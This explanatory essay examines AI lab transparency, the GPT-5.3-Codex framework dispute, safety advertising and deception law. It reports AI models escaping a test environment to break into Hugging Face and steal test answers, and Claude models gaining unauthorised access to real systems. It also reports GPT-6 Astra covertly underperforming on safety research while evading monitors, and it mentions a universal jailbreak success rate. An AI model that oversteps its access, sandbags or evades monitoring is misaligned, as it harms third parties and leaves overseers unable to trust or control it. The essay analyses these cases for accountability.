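The average score fell from 58 to 40 partly because the researchers changed the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several indicators stricter so that companies would get points only for useful information. They also scored four companies for the first time, and these got between 14 and 32 points. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

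Some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, yet it still had one of the three highest scores. The share of companies the researchers contacted that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

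A high score doesn't mean a model is safe. A company gets the point for risk tests if it runs them before release and publishes the results, however bad they are. If IBM replaced its model with a more dangerous one and documented it equally well, it would still score 95. Under Jacovi and colleagues' test, any trust in the model's safety that came from the score would be unwarranted.

Disclosure can help outsiders judge whether a model is safe, but only if it is detailed enough. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published risk tests but often left out what an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a good score came from memorized answers.

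The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Both have since released newer models, so the scores may not reflect what the companies disclose now.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. The dispute concerned one row of a table in the framework.

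OpenAI uses the table to define two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in this area, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. In simplified form, the row for such models is:

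| Risks | Required safeguards |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks become more frequent. | Security controls |
| "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can get around OpenAI's controls could stop OpenAI from tracking other risks. | Protection against misuse, for release outside the company |
| | Protection against misalignment, for large-scale use inside the company |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Misalignment means a model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them. OpenAI mentioned long-range autonomy in the risks column but not in the safeguards column.

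The Midas Project argued that OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because it had treated the model as High, and that it didn't appear to have put them in place. In the system card, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

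The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. Misalignment safeguards address the danger of a model getting around OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI described that danger only for autonomous models. In another table, OpenAI plans to require a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High ability. That rule would add little for cybersecurity if every model with a High cybersecurity ability needed the safeguards anyway.

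But OpenAI also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments it could use to show that its protection against misalignment is good enough. This suggests that OpenAI could meet the requirement by giving evidence in a formal report that a model lacked autonomy, but couldn't skip the requirement for that reason. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, interpreted the row much as the Midas Project did, long before the dispute. It concluded that High models "probably" needed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The critics' reading fits the wording better, though OpenAI could sincerely hold its own.

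Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company kept its promise only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and outsiders couldn't check that. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as the benchmark TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that "internal expert judgments" had confirmed the result. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

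As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have ruled on the dispute. California's attorney general can enforce a state law that requires labs to follow their own frameworks, but the office would not say whether it was investigating.

### Promises that a lab can reinterpret

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its model met the condition. It published its interpretation almost ten months after the rule, in the system card for that model, so nobody could have used the interpretation to predict what OpenAI would do.

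Labs need to revise their frameworks as they learn about new dangers, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document". But a revision can weaken a promise. Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Under the revised version, it can release a model rated High once it has reduced the risk enough. It can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI promises to announce any such change, so readers would at least know about it.

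In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under California law. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own practices, which may go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI promises in the new document to use "appropriate" safeguards that reduce risks to "acceptable levels". Outsiders will find it harder to show that OpenAI has broken a promise this vague than one that names a particular safeguard.

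OpenAI's strictest promise is to halt further development of models at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet "a Critical standard". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses that on 7 August the company determined that its Astra models may have reached this level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, but some work on Astra continued under stricter controls.

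Readers can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise, because OpenAI decides what the Critical standard is. But OpenAI gave something up by pausing, so the pause is better evidence of caution than the promise itself. It is weaker evidence that the framework caused the caution, because OpenAI was also dealing with a serious security incident.

A careless lab could copy a careful lab's safety framework word for word, so publishing one is little evidence that a lab is careful. But it does let critics hold the lab to its commitments, which are most useful when outsiders can tell in advance what would break them. Without OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Midas Project could have accused the company of taking a risk but not of breaking a commitment.

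### When OpenAI told the public about its incidents

Incidents are a harder test of openness than system cards, because a lab doesn't choose when they happen. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model, with some involvement by GPT-5.6 Sol. Other models had begun to get around OpenAI's controls weeks earlier.

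| Event in 2026 | Happened | OpenAI noticed | OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models first reach the internet | 26 May | Late May | August |
| Models' activity causes an outage inside OpenAI | 4 July | Around 4 July | Early August |
| Models break into Hugging Face | July | July, reportedly a week late | Week of 20 July |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes most of its early dates from a talk that OpenAI gave on 5 August. According to Willison, OpenAI found out about the break-in when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled because an attacker had used them. The report that OpenAI didn't notice the break-in for a week came from Reuters' unnamed sources, and the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites it in a letter from several states to OpenAI.

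OpenAI disclosed the break-in less than three weeks after it happened, but it came out only later that OpenAI had seen models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue. Constantin (2026) reports this in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an article on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August with a link to an outside investigation. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. People who read only about the break-in in July would have thought OpenAI less negligent than it was.

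A delay doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything, because investigations take time and first accounts can be wrong. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with entries for July, August and September, OpenAI explains that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. But a lab can publish the date when it first noticed something wrong before it fully understands the incident.

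OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the break-in, because California's disclosure rules didn't cover it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But staying silent would have been risky, since Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had disclosed four incidents by 9 September. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its rivals either to look for such incidents or to admit ones they already knew about. These two explanations would reflect very differently on the companies, which is another reason to publish when each incident was discovered.

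OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models. That is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI looked thoroughly, and in August it acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a problem that, unlike the previous one, no outside victim could have exposed. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as research on making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

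A lab that cared only about looking safe could have withheld this finding, so the disclosure is better evidence of openness than the one about Hugging Face. It also gives readers a reason to doubt some of OpenAI's earlier claims. In February, OpenAI cited its monitoring of internal use as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to be misaligned. The new finding concerns a different model, but it shows that OpenAI's monitors can miss a model that quietly underperforms.

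### Good and bad reasons to withhold information

A lab can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose it runs ten safety tests, its model does badly on three, and it publishes only the other seven. A lab whose model did well on all ten could publish the same seven results, so readers can't tell the two labs apart. Assuming the worst about anything a lab leaves out would be unfair to labs with good reasons for leaving it out, but a lab with something to hide can give the same reasons.

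In its framework, OpenAI allows itself to redact or summarise results to protect "intellectual property or safety". How much a lab can fairly withhold depends on the reason:

| Reason | What a lab can fairly withhold | What it can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The method that defeats a safeguard | That the method exists, and how long testers took to find it |
| Misuse | Questions and answers about making weapons | The model's score and how experts did on the same test |
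| Fair testing | Questions that future models should not see in training | What the test measures and how the lab scores it |
| Trade secrets | The design of the model and its training data | The results of safety tests |

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows how a lab can publish a result without the method. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. With up to 200 tries at each request, it worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests. OpenAI didn't publish the jailbreak, so an attacker learns that the safeguards can fail but not how to defeat them.

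Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold safety test results. A detailed description of training data could help a rival build a better model. Learning that a model failed a test would help the rival much less, though it might use the failure to win customers.

A lab can guard against selective reporting without publishing everything. It could list its tests before it runs them, and later mark each result as published, summarised or withheld, with a reason. Readers of the invented report would then see that three of the ten results were missing. They wouldn't know what those results were, but they could ask for them. An outside tester with confidential access could also check whether the lab's reasons were genuine.

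## Does admitting danger earn trust or advertise it?

Few people outside the field read a lab's reports on its own failures. In July 2026 Anthropic reached a much larger audience with a commercial that raised the dangers of AI, shown during the football World Cup. A company that calls its own technology dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest, which is normally a reason to believe it, but talk of danger can also be good publicity.

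### The "hard questions" advertisement

The 90-second film sets photographs to the voices of people asking about AI. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes an opening in which a house burns and someone asks "Can AI be trusted?" over what looks like surveillance footage of software scanning the faces in a crowd. Another voice asks who will "hit the brakes if we need to", and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The questions become hopeful about halfway through, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions*. One speaker wonders whether AI could help her be a better teacher and mother.

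STALKR, a firm that researched the pictures, describes some of them in *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) as "outright provocative imagery" meant to raise questions in the viewer.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote "i thought this was satire". TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* points out that he is hardly neutral. Comments under the video ranged from "dystopian marketing slop" to "thought-provoking". Landymore objected that Anthropic makes a show of worry to persuade people that it is the good company in a bad industry. Anthropic also had a financial interest, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck comments on Anthropic’s new ad* (2026) links to an Inc. article whose headline suggested that investors might see the film as a pitch.

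The defence is that Anthropic was being candid. *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the film, cites a survey of 52,000 Americans about their hopes and concerns, so the company had reason to think that viewers already had these worries. It had also given similar warnings where it had no product to sell, writing in a June blog post that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A film that showed only cures and happy families would have left out the dangers the company describes elsewhere. Fast Company Middle East describes a bind in which a cheerful AI advertisement trivialises serious issues and a solemn one looks disingenuous.

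This is a fair reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't give viewers a reason to trust Anthropic more. The film consists almost entirely of questions, which can't turn out to be false. Nobody in it mentions a fault in Claude or a mistake by Anthropic. A careless lab could have hired the same agency and bought the same slot for no more money.

### Why admitting a weakness persuades people

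Psychologists call a message two-sided if it includes arguments against its own conclusion. Some two-sided messages answer those arguments ("our chatbot sometimes gets doses wrong, so a pharmacist checks each one"), while others leave them unanswered ("our chatbot sometimes gets doses wrong"). O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis compared both kinds with one-sided messages. It covered 107 studies and 20,111 people, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*.

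| Two-sided message | Credibility, compared with one-sided | Persuasiveness, compared with one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement that answers the objection | No clear difference (few studies) | No clear difference (few studies) |
| Advertisement that leaves it unanswered | Higher | No clear difference |
| Other message that answers the objection | Higher | Higher |
| Other message that leaves it unanswered | No clear difference | Lower |

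One likely explanation for the advertising results is that people expect advertisers to mention only good points. An advertiser who volunteers a bad point therefore seems unusually honest, but less so if they immediately explain it away. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising, which mentions both good and bad points, also found a gain in credibility.

Anthropic's film is closest to the second row, since it raises worries and doesn't answer them. If O'Keefe's result applies, the film would have made Anthropic more believable without making people much keener on Claude. The match is only approximate, because the studies mostly concern a product's drawbacks and the film is about AI in general.

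Any effect of admitting danger is probably small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices persuaders make, including whether to present one side of an argument or both, and concluded that the choice makes little difference. Weber and Popova (2012) collected 206 effect sizes from meta-analyses of persuasion and found a median correlation of 0.11, which is roughly the difference between a message that persuades 55 people in 100 and one that persuades 45.

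A related tactic is "stealing thunder", which means disclosing one's own bad news before someone else does. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) found that damaging evidence about a defendant did less harm with mock jurors when the defence lawyer raised it first than when only the prosecutor raised it, apparently because the jurors found the defence more credible. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used it on them.

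Both tactics depend on the audience thinking the speaker had something to lose. Once people suspect the speaker expected to gain, they see the admission as salesmanship, and many of those who mocked Anthropic's film accused the company of this.

The suspicion may not last, though. Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed research on the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time after people initially discount it for a reason such as an unreliable source. The effect was stronger among people who were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message. A viewer who takes the film for a public information broadcast and then learns who paid for it meets that last condition. But the effect also requires arguments that make a strong impression at first, and the film has few arguments.

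### When an admission is informative

As with a seal, an admission is informative only if a careful lab would be more likely to make it than a careless one. Suppose that, to begin with, the public thinks a lab is as likely to be careful as careless. The other figures are invented too:

- 80% of careful labs would run an advertisement about hard questions, and so would 70% of careless ones.
- A careful lab has a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given year and would disclose 60% of such incidents.
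- A careless lab has a 40% chance of one and would disclose 10%.
- Outsiders are equally likely to expose a hidden incident at either kind of lab.

| What the public learns | Chance at a careful lab | Chance at a careless lab | Confidence that the lab is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab ran the advertisement | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| The lab had an incident and disclosed it | 12% | 4% | 75% |
| The lab had an incident and hid it, and someone exposed it | 8% × chance of exposure | 36% × chance of exposure | 18% |

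The advertisement hardly changes the public's opinion. Disclosing an incident raises confidence even though it is bad news about the lab's systems, because a careless lab would usually have kept quiet. The gap between 75% and 18% also shows why an audience that responds well to stealing thunder can be acting sensibly and not just falling for a trick.

The benefit disappears if careless labs learn that admitting incidents earns trust. If they disclosed the same 60% of their incidents as careful labs, a disclosure would lower confidence in a lab from 50% to 33%, because it would show only that an incident had happened. Admitting incidents is therefore evidence of care only while careless labs find it harder to do.

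A lab's admission of danger is harder to fake when it is specific, risky for the lab, and checkable. A specific admission names what went wrong, so people can hold the lab responsible for it. A risky one exposes the lab to something it would rather avoid, such as a lost customer or an investigation, and the consequences have to be worse for a lab with more to hide. Outsiders can contradict a checkable one, so the lab takes a risk if it leaves out the worst part. The statement "AI raises hard questions" has none of these features, so a lab can gain credibility from it at almost no risk.

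### Admitting power and admitting fault

On 30 July 2026, three weeks after announcing the campaign, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. This is a much better admission than the film. Anthropic specified how many incidents there were and what the models did. The report was embarrassing for a company that had just advertised its concern about safety, and it raised questions about why the company's controls had failed. The owners of the systems could dispute Anthropic's account, and Anthropic said it planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, so the conflict of interest found in other audits could arise here too.

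The report is somewhat less impressive because it came only days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, when even a careless lab had a reason to speak.

Anthropic made a more useful commitment in the campaign's announcement than in the film. It promised to track and report what it does about the public's questions, and to be clear about where it might fall short. Outsiders can check whether such reports appear. But Anthropic set no deadline or measure of success, so it would be hard to show that it had broken the promise.

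According to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave investors a more specific warning in the amended filing for its share sale, saying that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The definition comes from Anthropic's safety framework, so readers can look it up. Mowshowitz found the warning highly scary, but an investor might find it exciting, because a company whose AI is about to speed up progress dramatically could be worth a great deal.

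Much of the labs' talk about danger is both a warning and an advertisement. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that the company's Mythos model had found tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities and that the world had little time to fix them. The warning was useful to people who maintain software, but it also advertised the model's abilities to potential customers. Admitting that a model is powerful may help a lab sell it, but the lab has far less to gain from admitting that it lost control of one. Readers can tell these two kinds of admission apart by asking whether a rival would want to repeat the admission to customers.

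### The accusation that labs lie about danger

Some critics think the labs invent the danger. Uljan Sharka, chief executive of the European AI company Domyn, told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were deliberately lying about safety (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). He says the technology has plateaued and that labs train their models to behave alarmingly to prop up valuations before the companies sell shares and to buy time until the products match the hype.

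Sharka has a commercial interest too. Domyn, recently valued at $2 billion, sells systems that compete with the American labs' and would benefit if customers saw the labs' warnings as a sales pitch. That interest doesn't make the accusation false, just as Altman's rivalry with Anthropic doesn't make the film good.

The evidence is against him on the main points. Models have kept improving since he spoke, so AI has not plateaued. The break-in at Hugging Face is also hard to explain as staged, because the victim was another company, which had noticed the attack on its own. His point about motive is stronger. Labs about to sell shares do gain from seeming to have something enormously powerful, whether or not they believe their own warnings.

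OpenAI and Anthropic replied that their fears are real and come from private tests and from models Sharka has never seen. That may well be true, but the public has to take the warning on trust. To refute the accusation, a lab has to publish something outsiders can check, such as a test others can repeat or an incident a victim can confirm.

### The lesson from the airlines

In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the warnings are bad publicity. Gioino argues that when Amodei keeps associating Anthropic with safety, he implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe and reminds people of what they fear. Airlines learned to avoid such reminders. Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large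 bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s with a campaign about its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

This is plausible marketing advice, though Pan Am is a single case and the bombing would have damaged the airline whatever its advertisements had said. It is a poor guide to earning trust. Flying was far more dangerous in the 1930s than it is now, and the airlines kept every hint of danger out of their pictures. Those pictures would have reassured passengers just as well if an airline had neglected its engines. Airlines today can leave safety out of their advertising with little harm to the public, because official investigators publish reports on crashes. If an AI lab stopped talking about danger, people would have fewer other places to learn about it than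 they do with airlines.

Gioino and the persuasion researchers could both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of trust. A warning might make Anthropic seem more honest and AI seem more frightening. Anthropic would then gain trust relative to its rivals, while trust in the industry as a whole fell.

### What the public thinks

Americans do distrust AI. Gioino reports several recent polls:

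- Gallup found that nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, a sharp rise in a year. Trust in how businesses use AI fell after two years of gains.
- Pew found that most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, and only a small minority expect its effect over the next two decades to be positive on balance.
- Quinnipiac found that more than three-quarters trust AI only rarely or sometimes, although more people are using it.

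These poll questions are about AI itself or the businesses that use it. The polls are only indirect evidence about trust in the labs, because someone could distrust a chatbot's answers and still think its developer is honest, or the reverse.

They also don't show how much of the distrust comes from the labs' own warnings. Amodei denied in August that such warnings were the main cause. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argued that "actually curing cancer" would win back trust and that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Amodei has given many of the warnings himself, so he has a reason to prefer this explanation, but warnings are not the only plausible cause. Fast Company Middle East mentions anger about data centres and a report that employers cited AI for 43% of US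 job cuts in May.

An experiment could separate these explanations better than a poll. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a lab's general warning about AI, its admission of a particular fault, an ordinary advertisement or nothing. They would measure trust in the lab and trust in AI separately, then again weeks later in case suspicion of the source had faded. To find out whether any added trust was warranted, they would also need to vary the lab's record.

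## When is a misleading claim about AI safety illegal?

American law forbids deceiving people, but no general law forbids a company to win trust it doesn't deserve. Whether a safety claim is deceptive depends mainly on how the audience understands it. A company can break the main US rule without meaning to mislead anyone, whereas Klenk and Noggle judge manipulation largely by the sender's aims.

### The American test for deception

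The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in business. In a policy statement of 1983, the FTC set out what makes a practice deceptive:

1. The company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as teenagers or sick people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
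3. The point is material, which means it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and so are claims about safety.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline. If reasonable people could read the advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A lab that advertises a 99% refusal rate it never measured has broken this rule, even if the figure turns out to be right.

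A company can make a true claim and still deceive people with the proof it offers. In 1965 the US Supreme Court ruled against Colgate-Palmolive over a television commercial in which a razor appeared to shave sandpaper softened by the company's shaving cream. The "sandpaper" was a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it. The Court held that the commercial was deceptive whether or not the cream could soften real sandpaper, because viewers thought they were watching a real test. By the same reasoning, a staged demonstration of a chatbot could be deceptive even if the chatbot can do what viewers saw.

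Every state also has its own consumer protection law. Many resemble the federal one, though the details vary.

### Three claims about one chatbot

Suppose the maker of a medical chatbot is considering three advertisements.

| Claim | Likely to mislead a reasonable customer? | Material? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We care deeply about safety" | No, because it conveys no definite fact | Doubtful | Legal |
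| "Doctors tested every version before release" (they tested only the first) | Yes | Yes | Deceptive |
| "Independently tested" (true, but every chatbot on the market would pass) | Yes, if customers assume the chatbot could have failed | Yes | Probably deceptive |

Lawyers call vague boasts puffery. The FTC generally ignores them because it assumes ordinary consumers don't take them seriously. A boast can lose this protection if the company places it beside something more specific, such as a chart of the injuries its chatbot has supposedly prevented.

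False claims are easiest to prosecute when they include a number. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without evidence.

The accounts of manipulation discussed earlier led to different conclusions about the third claim. The legal answer is clearer because it doesn't depend on whether the marketing team knew the test was a formality. A link to the 20 questions beside the claim wouldn't matter either if few customers would click it. The FTC would still need evidence of what customers understood the claim to mean, perhaps from a survey. If they took "independently tested" to mean only that an outsider had asked the chatbot some questions, the claim wouldn't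 be deceptive.

### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires labs to follow their own safety frameworks. It also bans companies that train the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

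Catastrophic risk here means only the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A lab that falsely announced that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon would probably break the rule. Falsely calling a chatbot suitable for 13-year-olds would not break it, though it might break ordinary consumer law.

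SB 53 exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A lab must meet both conditions, so it isn't exempt if it sincerely believed a reckless estimate or made a defensible statement while trying to mislead. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would need to show that its reading of its own framework was both sincere and reasonable. The care a lab took therefore matters under SB 53, unlike under the FTC's test.

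Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest of these developers, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A single false statement could easily be worth more than the fine, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit and the documents it would reveal probably deter developers more than the fine does.

### Whether the rule rewards silence

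A lab that publishes a candid estimate of its model's dangers gives the attorney general something to dispute, which it could avoid by publishing nothing. A cautious lawyer might therefore replace "we think our monitoring misses one incident in ten" with "we take monitoring seriously", which is less useful to the public.

Ordinary deception law also treats silence more leniently than false statements. In a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors, whose fuel tanks could spray hot petrol over the driver, the FTC decided that simply saying nothing about a danger is not usually deceptive. It instead found the company's silence unfair, a finding that requires proof of substantial injury.

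SB 53 does require some disclosure, however. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must report certain serious incidents to the state. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Failing to publish carries the same maximum fine as making a false statement. The good-faith exception also protects an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

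That answers the objection for required documents, though labs can be vague in them. The objection still applies to voluntary statements. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in was largely voluntary, and a lawyer concerned only with liability might have advised a much shorter one.

### What the states allege against OpenAI

The states' lawsuits over safety claims rely mostly on ordinary consumer law. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the suit combined claims of deceptive trade practices, negligence and product liability. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a reference to OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

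Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety for harmful products. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and has given dangerous medical advice. These harms alone would not make OpenAI's statements deceptive, so the states also have to identify what OpenAI led people to believe.

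| What OpenAI allegedly led people to believe | Why the states call it misleading | A difficulty for the states |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing | OpenAI allegedly rushed from one release to the next | "Adequate" is a matter of judgement |
| ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" | It allegedly gives harmful medical and poor tax advice | OpenAI may call this puffery, and it warns users about mistakes |
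| The app is suitable from age 12 or 13 | It allegedly exposes children to serious harm | They must show what parents think an age rating promises |
| More of OpenAI's computing power would go to safety research | OpenAI allegedly didn't keep the pledge | OpenAI may have meant it at the time |
| OpenAI is a non-profit | It has largely abandoned that status | The description was once accurate |

The claim about testing looks the most promising for the states, because OpenAI's internal records could show what it tested and what its staff thought of the results. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite several whistleblowers who said OpenAI knew of dangers it wasn't dealing with effectively.

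OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that the version for teenagers is designed to reduce their exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content, and that outside experts review its policies. OpenAI also wants rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced the teenage version. The states answer that it is far from clear that this version is less dangerous. A later improvement wouldn't make an earlier claim true, but it could affect what a court orders OpenAI to do now.

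The states coordinated their eight lawsuits and share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the suits, so they are not eight independent judgements. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models.

Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October, also alleging deceptive safety marketing (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). The Texas attorney general was running for the US Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, who competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). His candidacy and Musk's backing are reasons to read the accusations carefully, but they don't affect whether OpenAI's statements were true.

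### California's suit over testing

California's lawsuit of 16 November is more about how OpenAI tests its models than about what ChatGPT tells its users. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

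Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation, that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Even if this is true, the public disclosures may not have been deceptive. A list of 27 incidents is misleading if readers would reasonably take it to be complete, but much less so if OpenAI described it as a selection. The two totals could also be based on different definitions of an incident.

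In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. The first reply doesn't answer the charge of deception, because the fact that other labs have the same problem doesn't excuse a lab that told people it had the problem under control. The reports are more relevant, but OpenAI published them after making the statements Bonta is challenging.

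The suit also shows a limit of deception law. Hugging Face's harm didn't come from believing OpenAI's assurances, and someone choosing a chatbot may never have wondered how OpenAI isolates its experiments. Bonta has therefore added a claim of public nuisance, which concerns harm to rights the whole community shares and doesn't require anyone to have been misled. The complaint's title page cites public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, but not SB 53, although a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. California seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, along with any profits from the alleged violations.

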